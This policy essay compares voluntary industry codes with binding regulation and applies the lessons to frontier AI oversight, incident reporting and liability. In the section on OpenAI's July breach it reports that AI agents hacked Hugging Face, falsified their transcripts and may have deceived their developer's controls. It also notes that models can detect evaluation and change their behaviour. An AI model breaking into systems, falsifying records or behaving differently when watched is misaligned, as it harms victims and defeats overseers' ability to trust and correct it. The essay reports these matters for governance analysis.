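The chemical industry provides some of the best evidence on whether companies overcome these incentives. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, created the Responsible Care programme. Public trust in the industry had fallen sharply during the 1980s, partly because of the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes of practice. Nash, who studied such codes, found that trade associations write them when the public thinks their industry lacks self-control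 or is inherently unsafe. The September AI accord, which followed a summer of hacking incidents, fits that pattern.

The programme had several weaknesses that also appear in AI schemes. They need different remedies, so it helps to consider them separately, as *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) does for three of them.

**Companies can benefit from a rival's spending on safety.** Polls showed that people who lived more than a few miles from a chemical plant did not distinguish between chemical companies. A company that spent money on safety therefore improved its rivals' reputations as well as its own, and the rivals could save their money. Economists call this free riding. Similarly, an AI developer that prevents a disaster spares its competitors the public backlash.

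A very large company may have so much to lose from its industry's bad reputation that it will act even if others don't. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, give DuPont as an example and found that larger and better-known companies were more likely to join Responsible Care. This partly applies to AI, where a few companies dominate. But those companies also have the most to lose from delaying a release, and joining a scheme is much easier than following its rules.

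**The wording is vague.** The pollution code required members to make "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. A company could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. In effect, each company chose its own target. The association could reasonably answer that no single number would suit every chemical plant, but that is a good reason to set different targets for different plants, not to leave the choice to each company.

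**Nobody outside the scheme checks compliance.** Members assessed their own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. King and Lenox warn that a scheme like this can become a "smoke screen", because careful and careless members look the same from outside. If a careless company has an accident, it can use its membership to claim that it was following accepted practice.

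Defenders of self-regulation reply that companies can shame one another into improving. The chemical association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year, where leading companies could find the laggards and press them to improve. A chief executive may well dislike looking bad in front of peers. But this pressure works only if companies know how their rivals are doing, and AI developers keep much of their safety work secret from one another.

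**A company with something to hide has a good reason to avoid a voluntary review.** The Congressional Research Service pointed out that developers joining the early-access scheme of June 2026 may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results.

The opposite happened in the chemical industry, where King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to join the voluntary scheme, perhaps because they needed the good reputation more. Attracting the worst performers can be an advantage, since they have the most room to improve, but if the scheme doesn't change what they do, it only makes them look better than they are.

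**Members can change their minds.** A company is most tempted to drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. But a company that could never revise a promise would promise very little, and in AI some early promises will turn out to be mistaken. A sensible compromise would let companies revise their promises after several months' public notice, or with the agreement of an outsider who has seen the evidence.

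### Pollution under Responsible Care

King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same industry.

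Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler analyses they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, and they advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so members did improve. King and Lenox suggested that the programme might have helped non-members more, by drawing attention to them.

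The dirtier companies chose to join, so it is hard to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company it attracted. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to do this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted membership partly from facts that should have affected a plant's pollution only through membership, such as whether its owner had belonged to the trade association before the programme began. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. For comparison, pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year.

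That estimate assumes that earlier membership affected pollution only through the programme, which nobody can fully check. But the two studies used different methods, and neither found a benefit. The most cautious conclusion is that a well-known scheme with detailed codes and the backing of a powerful trade association did not make its members cleaner than they would otherwise have been.

In 2005 the programme began to require certification by an independent third party, which partly tests whether the lack of an outside check explains its earlier poor results. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared accidents at members' and non-members' facilities before and after the change, using data on 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010, and found no statistically significant effect. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement, and certification might have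 reduced pollution without reducing accidents. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the audits in the AI accord will be enough by themselves.

### A voluntary standard that seems to have worked

ISO 14001 is a voluntary standard for managing a company's effects on the environment, from the same organisation that helped write the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. It is also a process standard. According to *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management* in Issues in Science and Technology, companies must design a system for working towards legal compliance but don't have to comply fully. From its wording alone, one would expect ISO 14001 to have failed for the same reasons as Responsible Care.

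*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) estimated that ISO 14001 certification reduced the time a facility spent in breach of clean air rules by about 25 days a year. The study used compliance data from 2000 and 2001 for 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, 151 of which were certified by December 2001. It controlled for each facility's earlier record, its size and how often inspectors visited. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others did.

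The 25-day estimate is less certain than it sounds. Potoski and Prakash report that certified facilities spent 11.4% of the time in breach and the others 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. Most of the estimated effect therefore seems to come from the statistical adjustment for the fact that facilities chose whether to join. Potoski and Prakash also had no data on other voluntary schemes the same facilities might have joined, which could account for some of the effect.

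If the effect is real, outside audits are one likely reason. A facility needed an outside audit to get its certificate and further audits every year to keep it. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, so a certificate was also some evidence that the owner was serious. Regulators and plant managers repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that the audits discouraged deliberate shirking. The researchers present this explanation as a conjecture because they did not measure the audits' effect separately.

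But the law also helped, because the Clean Air Act already set out what these facilities had to do, and government inspectors could punish those that didn't. Facilities that inspectors visited more often were more likely to seek a certificate. ISO 14001 gave companies a better way to obey existing rules, and Potoski and Prakash do not claim that it would work if those rules were weaker.

This limits what we can learn about AI from the result. An American developer that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 has few rules on frontier models to obey, so a well-run management system can do less to improve its compliance. The standard could be more useful in the EU, where developers have legal duties that a good system would help them meet. AI is also harder to audit than chimney emissions, which an inspector can measure. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their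 behaviour.

### Orders and advice about the same software flaws

Cyber security provides a more direct comparison between orders and advice. In November 2021, CISA's patching directive, *BOD 22-01*, established a public catalogue of flaws that hackers are using, with deadlines for fixing them. Only federal civilian agencies have to meet the deadlines, and the list is advice for companies, state governments and everyone else.

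Agencies ordered to fix security flaws have done better than organisations that had a choice. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) draws on the security company Bitsight's scans of internet-facing systems at more than a million organisations. Federal agencies fixed 63% more of the catalog's flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points on average. For the most severe flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% in time, while other organisations fixed 34.2%.

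CISA's own figures show a similar pattern. In *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley reported that the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies, and by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure companies that had signed up for CISA's free scanning but had no duty to fix the flaws.

Agencies improved without the threat of a fine. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise those that missed a deadline. A government agency doesn't weigh profits as a company does, and its managers answer to superiors who can see that it is late. In the invented example, a fine of zero would change nothing, and a private developer might respond much less than an agency to a duty without a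 penalty.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Bitsight could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue. Larger organisations tend to fix listed flaws faster, and most federal agencies are larger than the average company, so size could explain some of the gap. CISA was also judging the success of its own directive. But the organisations it compared with federal agencies had volunteered for scanning and were probably more careful than most, which would make the directive's benefit look smaller than it was. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) found that there was still little data on how such directives affect organisations.

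A bigger difference from AI is that CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue only when a patch or another remedy exists, and an agency can tell when it has installed one. The evidence therefore suggests that a binding duty makes organisations take a known precaution sooner. We can infer much less from it about what would happen if a government ordered a developer to make its model safe, because no comparable remedy exists.

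Advice also seems to have had some effect. Across all the organisations in Edwards' study, half of the detected cases of listed flaws disappeared within about 175 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Listed flaws are more often severe, but even among the most severe flaws, organisations fixed the listed ones 2.6 times as fast. Some organisations would have fixed the listed flaws quickly anyway because hackers were exploiting them, so the catalogue doesn't account for the whole difference.

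Neither orders nor advice gives organisations more staff to fix security flaws. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to a Verizon report cited by the security company Tenable. In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced its earlier rules with a directive that ranks flaws by risk. Agencies must fix the most dangerous within three days and can put off the least dangerous.

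The new directive also relies on CISA being able to monitor agencies. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) explains that agencies report the state of their flaws automatically through a shared dashboard, and those that can't must file a report by hand every two weeks. No American or British agency can monitor AI developers nearly this closely, and a government that wanted to impose safety duties on them would need that ability.

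### What voluntary schemes do well

Supporters of voluntary schemes point first to speed. A government can start one without passing a law, which Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) give as a reason these schemes are popular with environmental officials. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe voluntary programmes as the mainstay of environmental policy in Germany and the Netherlands, where they replaced some traditional regulation. In the United States they mostly supplemented it.

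Voluntary guidance is faster to revise than a statute, but not always faster than other binding rules. CISA replaced its patching rules without a new act of Congress, because Congress had already given it the power to issue directives. A legislature could give an AI regulator similar power to revise technical requirements.

A better argument for starting with advice applies when nobody yet knows which precautions work. Suppose the tests in the earlier example would prevent expected harm of only 3 instead of 10. They still cost 4, so a law forcing every developer to run them would waste 1 each time. A voluntary scheme lets a few developers try the tests first, and others can ignore them if they turn out not to be worth the cost. This argument weakens as the evidence for a particular precaution improves.

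Voluntary schemes also spread shared methods. Several security companies have built CISA's catalogue into products their customers already use, so a business can follow the advice without looking for it. AI testers could similarly put a good safety test into the software that developers use to evaluate their models.

Finally, companies may be more open with people who can't punish them. Britain's AISI has found weaknesses in models that American companies had no legal duty to show it. If the law forced those companies to cooperate, some might answer every question through a lawyer and hand over as little as possible. Potoski and Prakash describe a similar fear among companies that an environmental audit would reveal their offences to the authorities. About 25 American states had responded by protecting companies that found a violation, promptly disclosed it and corrected it.

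Facilities in states with these protections were no more likely to adopt ISO 14001, and they spent more time violating clean air rules. Leniency may not have caused the violations, because states with more of them may have had more reason to pass such laws. Facilities also had better records in states that fined offenders less often, which could mean either that a cooperative approach works or that inspectors are more lenient when companies behave well. Friendly relations may help regulators learn more, but there is little evidence that they are enough without the power to act.

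### The conditions for success

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is probably the clearest success among industry schemes. The American nuclear power industry founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, to inspect its members' plants and press them to improve. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

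The institute had a powerful regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Twice, the institute showed the commission its assessment of a member, and the commission then carried out its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Members knew that ignoring the institute could lead to this, so they took its advice seriously even when the commission was not involved.

Nuclear power also had some advantages that AI lacks. The industry had few companies, like frontier AI development, but government regulation limited competition between them. A power company could close a reactor for repairs without worrying that a rival would get ahead in the meantime.

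In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said that effective schemes draw on outside pressure, either from campaigners or from the threat of government regulation, and have clear, impartial evaluation, often by third parties. They also give members a forum for changing the rules as circumstances change, which the regular meetings planned under the AI accord could provide.

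The accord's audits are a start on impartial evaluation, but Responsible Care's experience after 2005 suggests that audits can achieve little if companies face no consequences for failing them. Audits have a better record where an authority might act on the same conduct, as inspectors did under the Clean Air Act and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for reactors. This pattern is a reasonable guide but remains unproven, because it comes from a handful of schemes in very different industries.

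Expulsion is a milder sanction that an industry can impose by itself. The chemical association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored Responsible Care, but when King and Lenox wrote, a decade after the programme began, the association had never done so. A board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Part of the reason was antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors and often limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a shared code.

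The threat of expulsion also deters a company only if it values its membership. A factory that lost its ISO 14001 certificate could lose business, because some large customers, such as Ford, required it of their suppliers. A developer that left the AI accord would keep its models and customers, though it might get some bad press.

That leaves the threat of law, which companies have to believe. The threat is hard to believe now in the United States, where the administration presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. A more credible version would copy the nuclear industry's arrangement, with auditors sending serious findings to an agency that could stop a dangerous test or release.

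## How voluntary guidance becomes binding

A developer can ignore NIST's framework or the NCSC's advice until someone with power over the developer adopts it. Legislators can write the guidance into a statute, and a court can use it to judge whether a company was careful enough. A customer or an insurer can also require it in a contract, even where no law does.

### Safety frameworks under state law

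California and New York based their laws on the safety frameworks that leading developers were already publishing. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53 and in force since January 2026, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The duty to comply matters most because it makes a company's own promises enforceable. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework.

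The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased weights. Legislators left the choice of thresholds and safeguards to the developer. A developer must describe how it "approaches" incorporating national and international standards, so it could probably comply by explaining that it uses little of NIST's framework. It can also weaken its own framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could apparently drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February, without breaking the law.

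*Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026) rewrote New York's RAISE Act to closely follow the wording of California's law. The two laws now differ mainly in their deadlines, penalties and administration.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Same |
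| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
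| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, which will help it keep up with the technology. Large developers must also register with the office and help pay its running costs. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), registration is already open and the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team in November. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

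The fines are small for companies of this size and, on their own, a weak deterrent. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that late amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the final figure as $1 million. In the earlier invented example, safety tests cost a developer $4 million, while skipping them cost it $2 million in expected harm. If the developer had promised those tests in its framework, breaking the promise would save it $2 million before any fine. A $1 million fine would not outweigh that saving even if officials caught every violation. A $3 million fine would outweigh it only if they caught more than two-thirds of violations, and a $10 million fine would do so if they caught more than a fifth. Several violations could add up to a larger penalty, and a public lawsuit would also embarrass the company.

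Both states have also created a direct way to turn federal guidance into law. In the California version, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting if it is at least roughly as strict as the state's own rules. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead, and it breaks California law if it fails to do so. The developer can later opt out, but it would then have to follow the state's ordinary rules.

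Congress has not overridden any of these laws. In June two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan described in September would also override state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, although the Democrats' new majorities could produce a federal standard.

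California may soon require more. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law under which the state will certify independent organisations to assess AI models for safety. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives officials until May 2027 to publish the application criteria. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations, released by the state in November, that it set baseline standards itself, make independent testing compulsory and be able to order an emergency shutdown. Those changes would fix the main weakness of SB 53, that each company writes its own rules, but the legislature has not yet enacted them.

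### Legal defences for following NIST

Some states reward companies for following guidance instead of ordering them to. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a few practices, such as building AI meant to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Following guidance that NIST calls voluntary can therefore help a company avoid a penalty, which can reach $200,000 for a violation it cannot correct.

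Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, included a similar defence that also recognised ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators delayed the Act before its February 2026 start date. Ohio has offered a broader defence for ordinary cyber security since 2018. There, a company whose security programme reasonably conforms to a framework such as NIST's can use this as a defence against lawsuits claiming that poor security caused a data breach.

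These defences give companies a reason to adopt a framework before anything goes wrong. But they could protect companies merely for having good paperwork, since NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. The Texas defence reduces this risk because it covers only a narrow set of violations, which the company must have found itself.

### European standards and the code of practice

The EU has a more developed method of giving legal force to a voluntary standard:

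1. Legislators put a general requirement in a law. Under the AI Act, for example, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.
2. The European Commission asks European standards bodies to work out the details.
3. The standards bodies draft and approve a text, much as ISO does.
4. The Commission assesses the text and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a "harmonised standard".
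5. A company that follows the standard gains a "presumption of conformity". Officials must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

A company may still ignore the standard and prove its compliance in another way. But a bank that builds its own system for assessing loans would find it much easier to pass a published test than to persuade an official that its own test was good enough. Most companies in that position would follow the standard, so it would have much of the practical effect of a law.

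The EU is behind schedule in applying this method to AI. In 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the shortage of standards was a major reason the EU decided to postpone the high-risk rules.

Developers of general-purpose models have a temporary substitute, a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, though it does not give them a presumption of conformity. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code and has promised them "increased trust". A company that refuses to sign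 has the same legal duties and must show by its own methods that it meets them.

The AI Office's enforcement powers make the code more important from August 2026. The office can demand documents, obtain access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. If a company offers during talks with officials to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. California can also penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the developer can rewrite it.

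The code's legal status limits its force. Courts do not have to accept the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and a signatory can argue that it complied with the law even if it departed from the code. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how it will use them.

### Guidance as evidence in court

In an American or British negligence case, the victim generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result. Published guidance can help a court decide what reasonable care required. It shows that people knew about a danger and a precaution against it, so the defendant can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

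British law explicitly gives legal weight to advice for drivers. Much of the Highway Code is advice, and ignoring that advice is not an offence in itself. But under the Road Traffic Act 1988, either side in a court case may rely on a driver's failure to follow the code. Parliament has not given the NCSC's AI guidelines this status, although a lawyer could still present them as evidence of good practice.

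Following common practice does not guarantee a successful defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecast, and nor did most tugs of the time. The appeals court still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer that skipped a test could therefore lose a case even if its rivals had skipped it too, or if it had followed NIST's framework.

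If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it could cite advice published ten weeks before the breach, in which the Five Eyes agencies recommended monitoring agents' reasoning. It could also cite OpenAI's own estimate that its later monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI could reply that the agencies were mainly advising organisations that deploy agents, and that its monitors had improved since July. It could also argue that Hugging Face's losses were purely financial, since American courts often restrict negligence claims for such losses.

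Criminal law is no clearer. LawAI thinks there is a reasonable argument that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, covers break-ins by a developer's agents, but a court would have to settle hard questions about intent and corporate responsibility. LawAI wants prosecutors to test the argument and Congress to extend the law to developers that recklessly let their agents break in. So far, the known official responses to the breach, such as the subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, are investigations that have not determined liability.

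State attorneys general have gone further by suing over harm to users. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. In cases like these, a company's own safety claims may be more useful evidence than any government framework, because the dispute is partly about whether those claims were true.

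Bills in New York and Rhode Island, which the law professor Gabriel Weil helped to design, would make guidance less relevant in court. A developer could be liable for conduct by its AI that would be a crime or a civil wrong if a person had done it. The developer could be liable however careful it had been, as long as no user or intermediary had intended the conduct or been negligent. Following NIST's framework would not be a defense, but the developer would still have reason to use any part of it that prevented harm.

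### What buyers and insurers can require

A customer can turn guidance into a duty by writing it into a contract. A bank that rents a model could require the developer to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, report serious incidents within three days and let an auditor inspect its records. If the developer broke these terms, the bank could end the contract or sue. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman expects the act to affect many companies indirectly in this way, through the checks that businesses make on their suppliers.

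Britain already uses government purchasing to make a voluntary cyber security scheme binding on some suppliers. Since 2014 the government has required suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate for some contracts that involve sensitive information. The scheme, which the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supports, covers basic precautions such as firewalls and prompt software updates. No general law requires companies to get the certificate, but they cannot win those contracts without it.

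Governments can also use their buying power for other purposes. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), issued in March, requires officials to recommend how the state could avoid contracting with companies that courts have found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. It also allows the state's information security chief to review whether changes to federal purchasing rules improperly restrict suppliers.

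Powerful customers can enforce safety standards, but they can also penalise a company for keeping them. The Pentagon used a contract to push Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of its Claude models, but Anthropic would not permit domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. It ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, and LawAI reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider.

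Insurers lose money when a customer has an accident, so they have a reason to charge more, refuse cover or demand particular precautions. This can turn a recommended security measure into a condition of being insured. In 2022, for example, the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy. It said the manufacturer had wrongly stated on its application that it used multi-factor authentication, in which a password alone is not enough to log in. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.

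Something similar is beginning in AI, where the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. This may work well for a bank's payment agent, whose mistakes are frequent and limited enough for an insurer to estimate their cost. It is much less promising for catastrophes, which have too little history to price and could cost more than an insurer could pay. The largest developers may also be rich enough to do without insurance.

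### Who OpenAI had to tell about the July breach

Whether OpenAI had to tell a public authority about the Hugging Face breach depends largely on how each law defines an incident.

| Law | In force in July 2026? | Did it require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Arguably not |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | No | No. They use California's definition, so they might not require one next time either |
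| EU AI Act | Yes, but the Commission could not yet enforce it | Probably, on the Commission's interpretation |

Britain had no equivalent reporting law for frontier developers.

California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured. The third, catastrophic harm, requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The breach met none of these conditions.

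A model can also cause a reportable incident by deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. Arnold and Llerena divided this definition into three parts: the model must have used deceptive techniques against the developer, it must have done so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met the first part, but public reports did not yet show whether the agents had hidden their actions. LawAI has since noted that some agents falsified their transcripts, which makes deception easier to prove. The second part was arguably met too, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not deception. The third part is the hardest to meet, since the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. SB 53 also may not apply to the prototype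 that did most of the damage, because public information does not show whether OpenAI used enough computation to train it.

EU law provides a stronger case for a duty. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition includes serious harm to property, but legislators wrote it for finished AI systems, and it seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice therefore add serious cyber security breaches. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives a five-day deadline for reporting these breaches. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

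The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and OpenAI never planned to release the prototype. But the incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, two days before the break-in began. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act and that a report would then have to cover the prototype too.

OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office. Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of it from a blog post could still be right, since the formal report could have come later. In May, OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June break-in at an Australian government health portal. The European reporting duty might not cover an incident that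 involved only unreleased models.

### The gap in the reporting laws

Arnold and Llerena found a gap in the American laws, which often require a developer to report an incident only once it knows how serious the incident was. It may take an investigation to learn whether a model meant to deceive anyone or whether the risk of catastrophe has increased, and a report is supposed to give officials the information to start one. Under SB 53, if a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California unless somebody was hurt.

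This was partly deliberate. The State Assembly's analysis shows that late amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm. Even when a developer must report an incident, California requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but how much they report depends on how much they choose to assess.

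LawAI recommends basing the duty on events that a developer can observe, such as an autonomous cyberattack, the theft of weights or a model getting around its controls. The duty would apply whether or not anyone was harmed and would cover unreleased models. California could also compel records and testimony. These rules would clearly have covered the Hugging Face breach, and a company could apply them without deciding what its model intended.

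The main drawback is the number of reports. LawAI cites an Axios report that companies and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by frontier models. A small state office could not examine them all and might miss the few dangerous ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and file a brief notice first when a full report would interfere with stopping the harm. A sensible rule would require prompt individual reports of break-ins and stolen weights, and periodic summaries of lesser problems.

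Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Governments also need to pass on what they learn. California can send incident reports to federal officials, but LawAI found that the state has no authority to share them with other developers, whose models might have the same flaw.

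## One regulator or many

California lacks the authority to warn every developer about a flaw in one company's model, but a national regulator could have it. This is one reason some people want a single body in charge of AI. Others think several bodies could govern it better if they coordinated.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who makes decisions about AI | Who handles a problem that nobody planned for |
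|---|---|---|
| Single regulator | One agency | That agency |
| Sector regulators with a coordinator | Each regulator, within its own field | The regulator that the coordinator chooses |
| Polycentric governance | Many overlapping bodies, public and private | Whichever body they have agreed on |
| Fragmentation | Many bodies | Possibly nobody |

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom popularised the term "polycentric". In the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge small police forces into large ones, Ostrom and colleagues compared forces in American cities. They found that small forces usually patrolled their neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, while some specialised services, such as crime laboratories, could work better on a larger scale. Having many forces was therefore not a fault in itself, as long as they shared such services.

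Polycentric governance and fragmentation can look identical on an organisation chart, but in a polycentric system the bodies coordinate their work and know which problems none of them covers, and someone has to answer for those gaps. One way to tell the two apart is to ask officials at each body whom a developer should call if its agents escape, because in a polycentric system they would all give the same answer.

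The United States did badly on a similar test in June 2026, when members of Congress had to write to the administration to find out who could restore access to Mythos and Fable. Its oversight of AI was closer to fragmentation at that point.

### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority would deal with AI in banking, and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices. The regulators of finance, communications, competition and personal data already had a forum to coordinate their work on digital services. The government also planned a central team to coordinate regulators and look for gaps in oversight.

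Britain still relies on this approach. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but Britain has no such law. The government has abolished the department that was meant to house the central team, and the Cabinet Office's new AI Taskforce now steers overall strategy.

In the earlier example of the bank's agent, the Financial Conduct Authority could act against the bank for setting weak payment limits, but it would have much less power over the model's developer. The Treasury can let financial regulators oversee a technology company if the company's failure would threaten the financial system, but this oversight covers only its services to financial firms. If the same model helped a customer design a pathogen, no British regulator would clearly be responsible. The government acknowledged in 2024 that regulating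 AI according to the context in which it is used could miss risks from highly capable general-purpose models.

### The case for many bodies

AI has so many uses that one agency could hardly understand them all. Scientific American's editorial *Safeguarding AI Is Up to Everyone*, published in the early days of ChatGPT, pointed out that chatbots, drug discovery and self-driving cars all use AI differently. It called on American agencies to agree on common rules and then add their own for the industries they oversee.

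The Trump administration took a similar view in its national policy framework of March 2026. It advised Congress to regulate AI through sector regulators rather than a single rule-making body, as Gold reported in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*. This advice is sensible for a hospital's diagnostic tool or a bank's loan assessor, but much less helpful for frontier models themselves. The administration wanted national security agencies to understand those models and their risks, but that understanding would not by itself give the agencies authority to reduce the risks.

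Existing regulators also have staff, legal powers and experience with the companies they oversee, which a new agency might take years to acquire. A medical regulator knows what evidence to expect for a new device and can take a dangerous one off the market. But it may not know how to test a language model. If a dozen regulators each examined the same model, they would compete for the same few experts and repeat one another's work. They would do better to share a testing institute, as small police forces can share a crime laboratory.

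When one regulator makes a mistake, another may correct it. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China grounded the model the next day, and Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had approved the design, waited until 13 March. If the FAA had been the world's only aviation regulator, the 737 MAX might have kept flying longer.

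This protection works only if the regulators make independent judgments. Before the crashes, other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, so they repeated its mistake. AI regulators that all depended on one developer's test results would have the same weakness.

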